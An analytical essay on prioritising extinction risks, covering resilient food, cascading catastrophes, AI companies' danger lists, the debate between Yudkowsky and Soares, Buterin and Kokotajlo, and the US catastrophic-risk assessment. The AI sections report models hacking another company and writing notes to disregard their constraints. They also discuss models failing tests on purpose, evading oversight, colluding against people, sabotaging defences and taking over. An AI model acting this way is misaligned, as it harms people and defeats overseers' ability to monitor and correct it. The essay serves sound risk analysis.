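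That is a very good reason to pay for it, but it is based on lives saved rather than on extinction risk. Even in the worst row of the table, more than a billion people still have food. The preparations reduce extinction risk to the extent that they lower *e*, by making it less likely that a ruined civilisation never recovers and later dies out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the likelihood of such a permanent loss an open question. If collapse usually leads to recovery, resilient food saves an enormous number of people but hardly changes the risk of extinction.

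### Looking for weaknesses instead of hazards

The same drought can ruin one society and leave another almost unharmed. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, gives the example of Caracol, a Mayan city-state that went through two similar droughts. It showed few signs of breakdown during one, but the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The main difference seems to have been that war and inequality had weakened the city by the time of the crisis. Caracol is only one case, but Kemp also cites dozens of empires and kingdoms whose fall had some connection with droughts or small changes in climate, and many others that survived similar stress.

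A list of hazards would record Caracol's two droughts as the same risk. Kemp says that people who study ecological threats have moved from such lists to asking how whole systems fail. They now treat risk as the product of the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability once exposed, and their response.

Extinction researchers have made similar proposals. Avin and colleagues (2018) classified global catastrophes by the critical systems they would damage, how the damage would spread and why people might fail to stop it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues report that Avin's team listed 45 critical systems. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) also wanted to look "beyond hazards" in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which sets out a typology of vulnerabilities and exposures.

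The best argument for starting from critical systems is that it offers some protection against unlisted routes. Whatever triggers them, these routes will probably do their damage through something people are known to depend on, such as food, water or the ability to cooperate. But 45 systems are too many to protect equally, so someone still has to decide which ones matter most, and that requires judging which hazards are likely to damage them.

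### Double catastrophes

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show how one disaster can disable the defences against another, using the deadliest accident in aviation history as an example. After a terrorist attack at one airport, diverted flights crowded a smaller one. Aircraft there could no longer use the separate route for taxiing, and two of them collided on the runway.

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a possible global case. Governments respond to climate change with stratospheric aerosol injection, spreading particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The particles fall out within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If the replacement stopped, temperatures would rise by around 2 degrees a decade, ten times the rate of warming when the paper was written.

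Any working government would have a strong reason to continue. But a pandemic or nuclear war could destroy its ability to do so, and the sudden warming would then hit survivors who were already struggling to feed themselves. Baum and colleagues include human extinction among the plausible worst outcomes, but they do not claim that this sequence is likely, and they stress how hard the effects are to predict. They conclude that the decision to use the technology should depend on whether a global catastrophe is more likely with it, through a double catastrophe, or without it, through climate change alone.

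Kemp similarly argues that the typical result of cooling the planet this way may be better than unchecked warming, but the worst result is worse. *Democratising Risk* applies the idea of "response risk" to the study of extinction, warning that researchers in the field could recommend measures that do more harm than good.

Separate estimates for pandemics, wars and climate change would miss most of this danger. Suppose two catastrophes each have a 10 per cent chance of happening this century. Either one alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, but this rises to 1 in 10 if they happen close together. Counted separately, they contribute about 0.02 per cent to the risk of extinction. If they are unrelated, the chance that both happen in the same decade is about 0.1 per cent, which adds only 0.01 per cent to the risk. But if one of them triggers the other half the time, the pair adds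 0.5 per cent, 25 times the separate total. The figures are invented, but they show that coincidence matters much less than whether one disaster causes the other.

Disasters can also partly offset each other. Baum and colleagues point out that a nuclear winter would do less harm if it came during intense global warming. They recommend studying the system as a whole, and favour measures that help after many combinations of disasters, such as food stockpiles, seed banks and self-sufficient communities.

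### Layers that fail together

Three layers of defence may add less safety than they appear to, because all three may depend on cooperation between governments. Governments that have stopped cooperating will be worse at preventing a catastrophe, containing it and helping the survivors.

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that governments cooperate this century. If they do, *c*, *g* and *e* for some risk are 10, 20 and 1 per cent. If they don't, the three are 80, 90 and 20 per cent. The risk of extinction is 0.02 per cent in the cooperative world and 14.4 per cent in the other, so the overall risk is about 1.5 per cent. But a researcher who asked separate experts how often each layer fails on average would hear 17, 27 and 2.9 per cent. Multiplying those gives 0.13 per cent, about an eleventh of the true figure.

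The formula is still correct, because *g* and *e* are defined as the chances of failure given that the earlier layers have already failed. If those layers have failed, governments are probably not cooperating, which is easy to forget when estimating each layer separately.

The example also shows why risk factors can be worth working on. Cutting the chance of failed cooperation from 10 per cent to 5 would almost halve the total risk, as would halving *c*, *g* or *e*. It is less clear whether diplomats could achieve that cut, or tell afterwards that they had. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether the next pound would do the most good spent on single risks, classes of risk or risk factors.

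Strengthening one layer can weaken another, which their calculations leave out. Travel restrictions slow a pandemic but might also delay research on a treatment. Similarly, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suspect that specialisation and dependence on distant suppliers are making humanity less resilient, yet continued international trade is one of the most valuable measures in the food model. In that model, 94 per cent of people can be fed without any trade if harvests are normal and food is used just as carefully, so dependence looks harmless until harvests fail. A sensible policy would be to agree in advance to keep food trade open, while helping countries prepare to feed more of their own people in case the agreement breaks down.

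### Survivors with an enemy

Resilience is weakest against what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call agency risk, the danger from an actor who is trying to reach everybody. Such an actor would look for the hidden stores that could help people survive a famine.

Shelters may protect against some routes to extinction much better than others. The philosopher Karim Jebari proposed underground refuges with permanent crews and their own supplies. Beckstead thought that more refuges would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide much of the same protection. Both were thinking largely of disasters in which nothing would be hunting the survivors. A refuge might give almost no protection against the AI ruler that worried the Existential Risk Observatory.

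For such an AI, *e* may be close to 1 and very hard to lower. Under Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' rule, the money should then go to the earlier layers instead of resilience. This seriously limits the value of strengthening shared steps, because many of the broadest measures, such as food and shelter, belong to the layer that protects least against what Ord considers the largest risk.

In his table, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and impacts together carry an existential risk of about 0.11 per cent. If resilient food halved that risk, which is optimistic, it would reduce total risk only as much as cutting the risk from AI by one part in 180. The forecasting tournament's superforecasters saw a much smaller gap between nuclear war and AI. On their figures, halving the extinction risk from nuclear war would reduce total risk as much as cutting the risk from AI by a tenth.

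Some advocates of resilient food still think it is the better buy. In *Long Term Cost-effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) ran simulations with many possible values for each uncertain quantity. They found a probability of at least 84 per cent that the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient food does more for humanity's long-term future than money spent on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities). A companion paper, *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (2021), puts the corresponding probability at 50 to 88 per cent for spending about $40 million on plans for a world without working industry.

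These results depend heavily on how often a famine or an industrial collapse would do permanent damage, which nobody knows. They also predate most of the recent progress in AI, and David Denkenberger, the lead author of both papers, works for ALLFED. But the argument concerns only the first tens of millions of dollars in a field that has had very little funding. In the companion paper, Denkenberger and colleagues say that AI safety is the more important cause and should receive more money in total. A foundation could accept their argument, pay for the pilot plants and the trade agreements, and still give most of its budget to AI safety.

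## Advanced AI: a short list of tracked dangers or action at the source

A foundation that gives most of its budget to AI safety still has to decide which dangers to work on. An advanced AI might help someone build a weapon, break into the computers that run essential services, deceive the people in charge of it, or do something nobody has thought of. AI companies and the European Union have mostly responded with short lists of dangers to test for. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think such lists are useless against an AI far more capable than people, and want everyone to stop trying to build one. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather make the world harder to attack by any route.

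### How a danger gets onto the list

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, keeps one of the best-known lists. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capabilities: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a lower threshold, High, and an upper one, Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must reduce the risk enough before releasing it. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them.

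The company tracks a capability if the danger from it meets five criteria:

- OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost.
- The harm would be new, in that nobody could cause it on that scale, or that cheaply, with the tools of 2021.
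- People would feel the harm immediately, or would have no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI studies five other capabilities without tracking them, because they don't meet all the criteria. These are a model's abilities to act for long periods without human direction, survive and copy itself, deliberately do badly in tests, undermine its own safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons.

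Measurement matters because a promise to stop at a threshold means little if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. But requiring measurement favours dangers that people know how to test for, whether or not they contribute most to the risk of extinction. Asteroid surveys benefited from the same bias. A model that fails tests on purpose is dangerous because it can deceive its testers, which also makes it hard to measure. The first criterion also excludes unlisted routes, since nobody can identify the causal pathway of a route they haven't thought of.

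Deliberately failing tests and undermining safeguards look like shared steps, because many routes in which an AI acts against its developer's wishes would involve one or the other. OpenAI partly allows for this by requiring that, once a model is rated High in any tracked category, the case for its safeguards hold up despite any ability to undermine them that testers have found.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. The Commission released it on 10 July 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

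Signatories must also look for other risks, including examples such as major accidents and concentration of power. They start from five broad types, such as risks to public health and to society as a whole, and take account of past incidents and near misses. They must define measurable levels for each risk they find, but can judge a risk outside the named four by another standard if levels don't suit it. So OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can measure it, whereas a company following the EU code must list the danger first and then work out how to judge it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this wider search as an advance on companies' earlier practice.

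The companies do most of the searching, though, and they have little to gain from finding a new reason to delay a product. The independent experts who led the drafting also complained that nobody at the EU's AI Office, which oversees the code, was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and they asked for a foresight unit.

The code has already lengthened OpenAI's list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, covers all four of the EU's named risks. One of these is manipulation, which the first version of the Preparedness Framework tracked as persuasion until OpenAI dropped it in the 2025 revision. The company has no levels for manipulation yet and calls most of its levels for loss of control "exploratory". Regulators could add these dangers to the list without being able to supply tests for them. When it published the new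 document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### The list in use

Fortune (2025) reported that before the 2025 revision, OpenAI had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Some experts praised the revision's clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns.

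The list was seriously tested in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of the company's models to do so, and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

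The tracked category had given OpenAI a reason, settled in advance, to slow down. But in August the company also decided that it needed to go beyond the framework. It had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI now monitors all tool-using training and tests of its most capable models, and estimates that this takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored.

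In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI set up a separate system to monitor models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. None of these behaviours is a tracked category. An analyst told NPR that the process was still internal and voluntary, but a step in the right direction.

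The three tracked categories appear not to have changed since April 2025, but OpenAI has substantially expanded the safeguards around them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes defence in depth, in which the company isolates models during research, tests and closely monitors them while only its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse on release. Much of this would help whatever the danger, so OpenAI, known for selective blocking, has moved some way towards broad coverage.

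### Pandemic viruses and everything else

Other critics think the companies test for too few weapons. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, published in TIME in February 2026, the security specialists Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that testing concentrates on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus and neglects states and organised groups, as well as explosives, chemical weapons and diseases that don't spread from person to person. The technical steps differ for each weapon, so a model's score on pandemic viruses is a poor guide to how much it could help with the others.

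OpenAI does rely on such a substitute. In a footnote to its framework, OpenAI explains that it prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and that it uses the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category.

Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) extends the complaint to ordinary terrorism. It argues that companies should consider how likely each misuse is as well as how bad it could be, because terrorists already kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives.

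This is persuasive as advice on saving lives. In its newer framework, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in one incident. The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, yet none of the framework's four categories covers conventional explosives.

Moving an AI company's testers from pandemics to explosives is poor advice for anyone whose main concern is extinction. Conventional bombs could not kill everyone, so the move might do less to prevent extinction even if it prevented more deaths in most years.

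Some of Hersman and Nelson's criticism matters for extinction too. A state could use routes that a lone amateur could not, so testing whether a model helps novices won't show how much it helps a government laboratory, though OpenAI's Critical threshold does cover help to experts. Hersman and Nelson also warn that someone who explores a smaller attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so companies that ignore smaller attacks could miss an early warning. Jeff Kaufman expects that people who want to end humanity won't bother with small attacks, but Aum Shinrikyo's record fits Hersman and Nelson's account better.

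They want governments and companies to share their knowledge. Companies lack secret intelligence about states and terrorists, while governments know less about the models and what users ask of them. OpenAI acknowledges this limit on companies' knowledge in the case of nuclear weapons, which it says nobody can fully study outside a classified setting. Tracking more dangers would therefore require shared information as well as more testers.

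### Predicting the loss without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares would not be satisfied with a longer list of tracked dangers. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligent AI, one much better than people at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's. Developers train an AI until it behaves as they want rather than writing its aims by hand, so it may end up with aims that nobody chose. Almost any such aims could be deadly because, as Omohundro argued, an AI could pursue them better by taking resources people need to live.

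The two authors don't claim to know how such an AI would kill everyone. They argue that people can be confident of losing to a superintelligence without being able to say how, just as a beginner can be confident of losing to a chess grandmaster. Anyone who could predict the grandmaster's moves would already play as well as the grandmaster.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, blocking routes fails because the next easiest route may be one that no human has imagined, so nobody can tell whether closing the easiest has reduced the danger. The attacker-defender models touch on this problem only indirectly. People also couldn't learn by trial and error, because they would not survive the first error. Yudkowsky and Soares see stopping development as the remaining option, and call for an international agreement to halt work on more powerful AI everywhere, with close control of the advanced chips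 it needs.

Unlike RAND's conclusions, this argument doesn't depend on a complete list of routes, but it does depend on how much a contest between humans and AI would reward ability. A careful child can draw every game of noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, and a good chess player can beat a better one who starts without a queen. Humans would start with all the factories, power stations and armies. Predicting their defeat requires judging that the AI's greater ability would outweigh this head start. The comparison with ordinary chess can't show that it would, because both players start with the same pieces.

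Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reply. A child can learn noughts and crosses completely, but nobody understands biology, computer security or human psychology that well, so a more capable player could use rules that its opponents don't know exist. People may also lose their head start before any conflict begins, if they hand control of factories and weapons to the AI because it runs them better.

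### Buterin's case for hardening

Buterin was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others about how superintelligent AI might arrive. In one of its two endings, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AIs whose aims differ from those of its staff. The AIs win the trust of business and political leaders, then kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) quotes much of Buterin's reply and answers it point by point.

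Buterin accepts, for the sake of argument, everything in the scenario up to the final catastrophe. He then argues that the AI is far from certain to succeed with any of its main tools (biotechnology, hacking and persuasion) because defences would improve too. If the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, as the scenario describes, he says the second-strongest should by then be able to fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps. People might even wear devices that make treatments and inject them as soon as an infection starts. He wants everyone to have an AI that runs on their own equipment and is loyal to them, to protect them from manipulation.

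He describes this as armouring the sheep instead of hunting down the wolves. Hunting down every possible attacker would require universal surveillance under a single dominant power. No such system exists, and if one did, a powerful AI could capture it and use it to attack. It would be much harder for an AI to turn the air filters in a million separate buildings against the people inside.

Buterin accepts that a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous, but thinks an outcome far short of a clean victory would still have value. Such an outcome may be enough to prevent extinction, as RAND's survivor test suggests. Many of his measures would be worth having anyway, to protect against natural pandemics or human attackers.

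Kokotajlo agrees that protecting potential victims is preferable when there is a choice, but says that sometimes there isn't, so people should decide case by case. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour is not feasible. He sees superintelligence as the same kind of problem, and thinks the most important thing is for the most powerful AIs at any given time to have good aims.

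Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, had a more practical objection to hopes of this kind. If defences naturally keep up with attacks, he asked, where was the AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why had nobody built it before the problem appeared? He added that even after Covid, governments had not shut down laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The United States banned federal funding for much of that research only in July 2026, more than six years after Covid appeared. Defences do improve after a warning, but too slowly to work against the AIs the scenario describes.

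### How strong, and how soon

One reader of the exchange suspected, largely correctly, that arguments about how an AI would attack are really about how much more intelligent than people it would be. Someone who expects a modest advantage can examine each weapon and find ways to resist it, as Buterin does. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who joined the discussion, expects an overwhelming advantage. He thinks examining each weapon misses the point, because the AI would probably find a better method than any people could come up with.

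Buterin thinks powerful AI will take longer to arrive than the scenario supposes, and says his arguments get stronger the longer it takes. Kokotajlo agrees that a slower arrival would leave more room to develop and install defences, but he thinks a friendly AI probably couldn't overcome a six-month lead during a very fast advance. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, though he expects the extra work of giving an AI good aims to put a company further behind than that.

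Whether six months is a long time depends on the rate of progress. Suppose capability can be measured on a single scale and doubles at a steady rate. The table shows how many times more capable the leader would be than a rival three or six months behind.

| Capability doubles every | Rival 3 months behind | Rival 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
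| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

At the slowest rate the rival is a near equal, and at the fastest it may be hopelessly outclassed.

Tom Davidson, who also studies fast AI progress, replied that a gap of six months looks fine if a takeover needs years of building. An AI that must build factories and robots can't finish much faster by thinking harder, and its rivals could spend those years installing defences. That delay gives no protection against an AI that only needs to persuade people who already control the factories.

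### Defences that the AI would build

Buterin's plan also needs somebody trustworthy to build the defences. Kokotajlo pointed out that in the scenario, the first superintelligent AIs use their lead to arrange mergers or drive rival companies out of business. After that, every advanced defence would come from the AIs it was meant to stop, and they could build it badly or not at all. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who would build tools to resist the AI's persuasion before the AI could interfere.

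Davidson thought people could catch this kind of sabotage. They could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own 50, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning sign. Developers could then train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo doubted it would be so simple. An AI could fund much impressive defensive work and neglect only the few projects that would seriously hinder it, and people would disagree about whether the omission meant anything.

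He compared this with the public's inability to make OpenAI adopt reforms that outside experts favour. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, objected that a few non-profits have little influence on OpenAI, but almost all of civil society together with the US government would have a great deal. If an AI's entire company suspected it, the AI would face the equivalent of that larger coalition. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he expects the company's leaders to trust their AI. By that point, whether hardening succeeds depends less on defensive technology than on whether the people in charge become suspicious in time.

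These doubts apply to real plans. In the August post on pacing, OpenAI said it expected AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Automated defenders may be the only ones fast enough, but if they share the attackers' faults, the company's several layers of protection will fail together.

Competition between AIs helps only if at least one of them is on humanity's side. Demski doubts that even hundreds of companies would be enough, since all of them would train their AIs by similar methods on similar data. Finnveden thinks several AIs with bad aims would have good reason to join forces against people and share the gains. Another participant suggested that one of them might defect, since an AI that would get a third from an equal three-way split might prefer to help humanity in return for 80 per cent. But people could not enforce such a bargain,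 as someone pointed out in the next reply, and the winning AI could break it once it no longer needed them.

### Who would enforce a halt?

If hardening depends on friendly AIs that may not exist, stopping development looks more attractive, provided the halt would last. Kokotajlo wants countries to regulate advanced AI together, roughly as the UN Security Council exercises authority without ruling the world. He thinks this could work even if attack is generally easier than defence.

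Noah Weinberger, a politics student, replied that the Security Council is a discouraging example. Its five permanent members can each veto a resolution, and two of them, the United States and China, are competing to build the most powerful AI. He thought agreements between middle powers, such as Canada and the EU, were more likely. Such agreements would do little to stop AI development in the leading countries. But the veto only affects agreements that go through the Council, and the United States and Russia have signed arms treaties directly with each other.

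Events in 2026 provide modest evidence that developers can stop. OpenAI paused some of its most valuable work for two weeks, and NPR reported in September that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those calling for a slowdown. But a short, voluntary pause by a company that intends to continue is very different from a worldwide ban that nobody may opt out of.

A halt can be the better choice even if it will probably fail. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a halt has a 30 per cent chance of holding, and that it removes the whole risk if it holds and none if it doesn't. The first row of the table uses figures that someone like Yudkowsky might find reasonable, with a 95 per cent risk of extinction that hardening cuts by only a fiftieth. In the second row, which is closer to Buterin's outlook, the risk is 10 per cent and hardening halves it.

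| AI's advantage | Risk with neither | Risk with hardening | Risk with an attempted halt | Risk with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming | 95% | 93.1% | 66.5% | 65.2% |
| Modest | 10% | 5% | 7% | 3.5% |

Attempting a halt is better than hardening whenever the halt's chance of holding is greater than the share of the risk that hardening would remove. The size of the risk doesn't affect which is better. Two people could therefore agree that the risk is 10 per cent and still disagree about whether to attempt a halt, and someone who favours a halt because they think the risk is enormous still has to explain why hardening would do so little to reduce it.

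Yudkowsky and Soares can reply to the sceptics that the difficulty of a ban doesn't mean the alternatives would work. Buterin's side can answer that any authority strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would itself be dangerous, and that if the ban failed after ten years and nobody had prepared, people would have no defences against the AI.

The last column suggests doing both, and people largely can. Air filters, better masks and more secure software don't require superintelligent AI, and a halt of only a few years would give people time to install them. The two plans conflict over defences that only very advanced AI could design, such as Buterin's wearable treatments, because a ban would prevent anyone from building that AI.

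Governments would also need to decide where a ban should begin, and the developers' thresholds are an obvious starting point. Yudkowsky and Soares would want the ban to begin well below those thresholds, since a model capable enough to be dangerous might also be able to hide the danger from its testers.

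## The US six-hazard assessment: choosing when probabilities are unknown

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the government to assess and plan for risks that could wreck civilisation or end the human species. The job went to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disaster relief. The department asked RAND for the analysis. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) concluded that most of the probabilities were too uncertain to use for ranking the risks. A government that accepts this conclusion still has to decide what to fund.

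### Six hazards from a list of examples

The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, would have set up a committee drawn from several agencies. The final law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, instead requires the two officials to consult 16 groups of senior colleagues, from NASA to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's definition. It requires expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years, and a comprehensive list of threats, including very unlikely ones.

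The law also gives examples of such threats: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and emerging technologies. RAND's team used these as its six hazards, narrowing "emerging technologies" to AI and covering synthetic biology under pandemics. The assessment therefore covers these six because Congress named them, not because anyone had shown that they were the six largest.

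Willis and colleagues acknowledge that other threats could appear at any time, and they want governments to keep looking for them. To explain how to manage a risk, they use the example of a severe solar storm that damages electricity grids, which isn't one of the six hazards. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, calls the assessment an "excellent starting point" and concludes from it that people may not be paying attention to the greatest risks. That is a good reason to treat the six as a sample of the dangers rather than a complete list.

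### How good the evidence is

For the assessment, a team reviewed research published from January 2013 to September 2023 and judged how well the evidence supported each finding. The table summarizes the findings.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing, by an unknown amount |
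| Asteroids and comets | One about 3 km across every 10 million years | Geological record and telescope observations | Constant or decreasing |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Increasing |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4 degrees | Good on near-term temperatures, poor on tipping points | Increasing |
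| Pandemics | Natural ones becoming more likely | Strong for natural ones, weak for accidents and engineered diseases | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, unclear when, where and with what global effects | Constant |

The team also charted particular scenarios by the quality of the evidence and the geographic reach of the damage. Hurricanes made worse by climate change and small asteroids are well understood, and their damage is mostly regional. Large asteroids are also well understood, but their damage would be global. AI, extreme climate change and deliberate pandemics are the least understood. The authors say the positions are qualitative judgements, so the distances between them are not measurements.

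Scientists may understand a hazard well and still be unable to stop it. Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption, which is about 670 times as likely in any year as a 3-kilometre impact. A hazard with more papers also doesn't necessarily have better evidence. Their search of the main academic database found 178 relevant papers on asteroids and comets, 88 on AI and only 16 on supervolcanoes, yet they rate the evidence on supervolcanoes well above that on AI.

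Their confidence about extinction is very limited. They have high confidence that people recover from events short of a catastrophe and that extinction is permanent, which is true by definition. They have medium confidence in what is known about recovery from past catastrophes, and low confidence about every other transition, including those from catastrophe to collapse or extinction. Low confidence means that the present understanding could easily change, not that the probability is low.

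The account of nuclear war changed within a year. The 2024 assessment says that severe ecological damage from nuclear war could cause extinction. Alvin Moon worked on its nuclear chapter, and Emily Lathrop worked on its AI chapter. In 2025 both joined Michael Vermeer in the RAND study that found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Climate models still give widely different results, so the two studies could reach different conclusions without either being careless.

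Willis and colleagues describe how each catastrophe could unfold, which parts of the chain of events scientists understand, and where people could intervene. They give two reasons for not organising the assessment around probabilities. For novel or poorly understood risks, they would have little confidence in an estimate from any source, including a structured survey of experts. The six hazards also arise from such different processes that a single number for each would leave out more information than it gave.

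This approach is reasonable for an assessment but harder to use for setting a budget. The assessment's advice to develop plans where the evidence is adequate applies first to small asteroids, regional volcanic damage and stronger hurricanes, none of which could kill everyone. But the assessment also warns against looking for solutions only where it is easiest to look. For the less understood hazards, it recommends research and plans that allow for uncertainty.

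### A rising total without a total

The assessment finds that global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably increase further in the next decade. This conclusion doesn't depend on knowing how large the risk is, because if some of the risks are rising and none is falling by much, the total must be rising. Only the risk from asteroids and comets may be falling, and it was already small.

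Better defences might outweigh the growing hazards, which is the weak point in the claim that total risk is rising. For pandemics, the assessment weighs easier bioterrorism and more travel against better detection and vaccines, and says the size of any overall increase is unclear. It is also not quite consistent about AI, since its table of trends marks the risk as increasing while its text says nobody can judge the change with any confidence. A rise in total risk is therefore plausible but less certain than the headline suggests.

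The changes come from technology, the quality of global governance, slow human development that leaves societies unstable, and interactions between the hazards. A pandemic or a nuclear war could leave governments unable to deflect an approaching asteroid. A warmer climate moves people and animals into new areas, where diseases can spread between them. Natural hazards may also interact, since the shock of a very large impact might set off a supervolcano.

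AI affects the most hazards. The assessment treats it mainly as something that worsens other dangers, such as war and pandemics, though it could also speed up vaccine development and help astronomers spot asteroids.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) is mainly about how risks interact. The federation, a think tank founded in 1945 by scientists from the atomic bomb project, held workshops with over 300 people on AI and biological, cyber, nuclear and military risks. Participants kept returning to the idea that the risk from AI comes from increasingly capable tools working through fallible institutions and infrastructure, rather than from any one field or attacker.

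The report uses a formula from national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers who might cause harm and what they can do, vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them do it, and consequence is the harm that follows. AI could raise all three by making attackers more capable, systems more opaque and the time to respond shorter. Risk is the product of the three factors, so if AI raised each by a quarter, the risk would nearly double (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.95). Three specialists who each looked at one factor would each see only a 25% increase.

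The formula works less well when the factors can't be separated. The federation notes that weak oversight of a very powerful AI is a vulnerability that could turn the AI itself into a threat. Estimating threat and vulnerability separately and multiplying them would then be misleading.

### An annex without a deadline

The Act required a plan as well as an assessment. Under the U.S. Code, the government must add an annex to its disaster plans with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that power, transport, communications, health care and water have failed, that state and local governments barely function, and that the armed forces can't do much to help.

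Congress asked for an assessment of each hazard, but for a plan that works whatever the hazard. In the three-layer model of defence, such a plan falls mostly under response and resilience.

FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy within a year of adding the annex, and a report to Congress is due within a year after that. But the Act sets no date for adding the annex, so neither deadline starts until the annex is added. The Act also gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

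Since then, debate in Washington has largely been about FEMA itself. The Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (January 2026) discusses President Trump's call to dissolve the agency in its current form and a bill that would restructure much of its aid. A council reviewing FEMA released its final report on 7 May, according to *FEMA Review Council Report, Like President Trump, Is Out of Touch*, a critical account by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. In its summary of the report, *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026), the consultancy KPMG expects FEMA to concentrate on catastrophic incidents while state and local governments take primary responsibility.

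That division in principle suits the Act's focus on disasters too large for the states, but it would depend on FEMA having the staff and a plan. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that FEMA issue a strategic plan with clear goals and plan its workforce properly, and the Department of Homeland Security agreed with the recommendations.

### Three plans in three futures

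Suppose a government or foundation has to choose a plan now, without agreed probabilities. It can guard the easiest route, spread its effort over all the listed routes, or strengthen the steps that many routes share. It considers three possible futures, in each of which doing nothing would leave a 10 per cent risk of extinction. The table shows the risk that would remain under each plan. All the numbers are invented.

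| Plan | One known route dominates | Risk spread over listed routes | An unlisted route dominates | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the easiest route | 3% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 3 points |
| Spread effort | 7% | 6% | 10% | 10% | 4 points |
| Strengthen shared steps | 5% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 2 points |

*Expected value* is the average result, weighted by the probability of each future. If the three futures are equally likely, strengthening shared steps leaves 6.3 per cent on average, guarding leaves 7.3 and spreading leaves 7.7.

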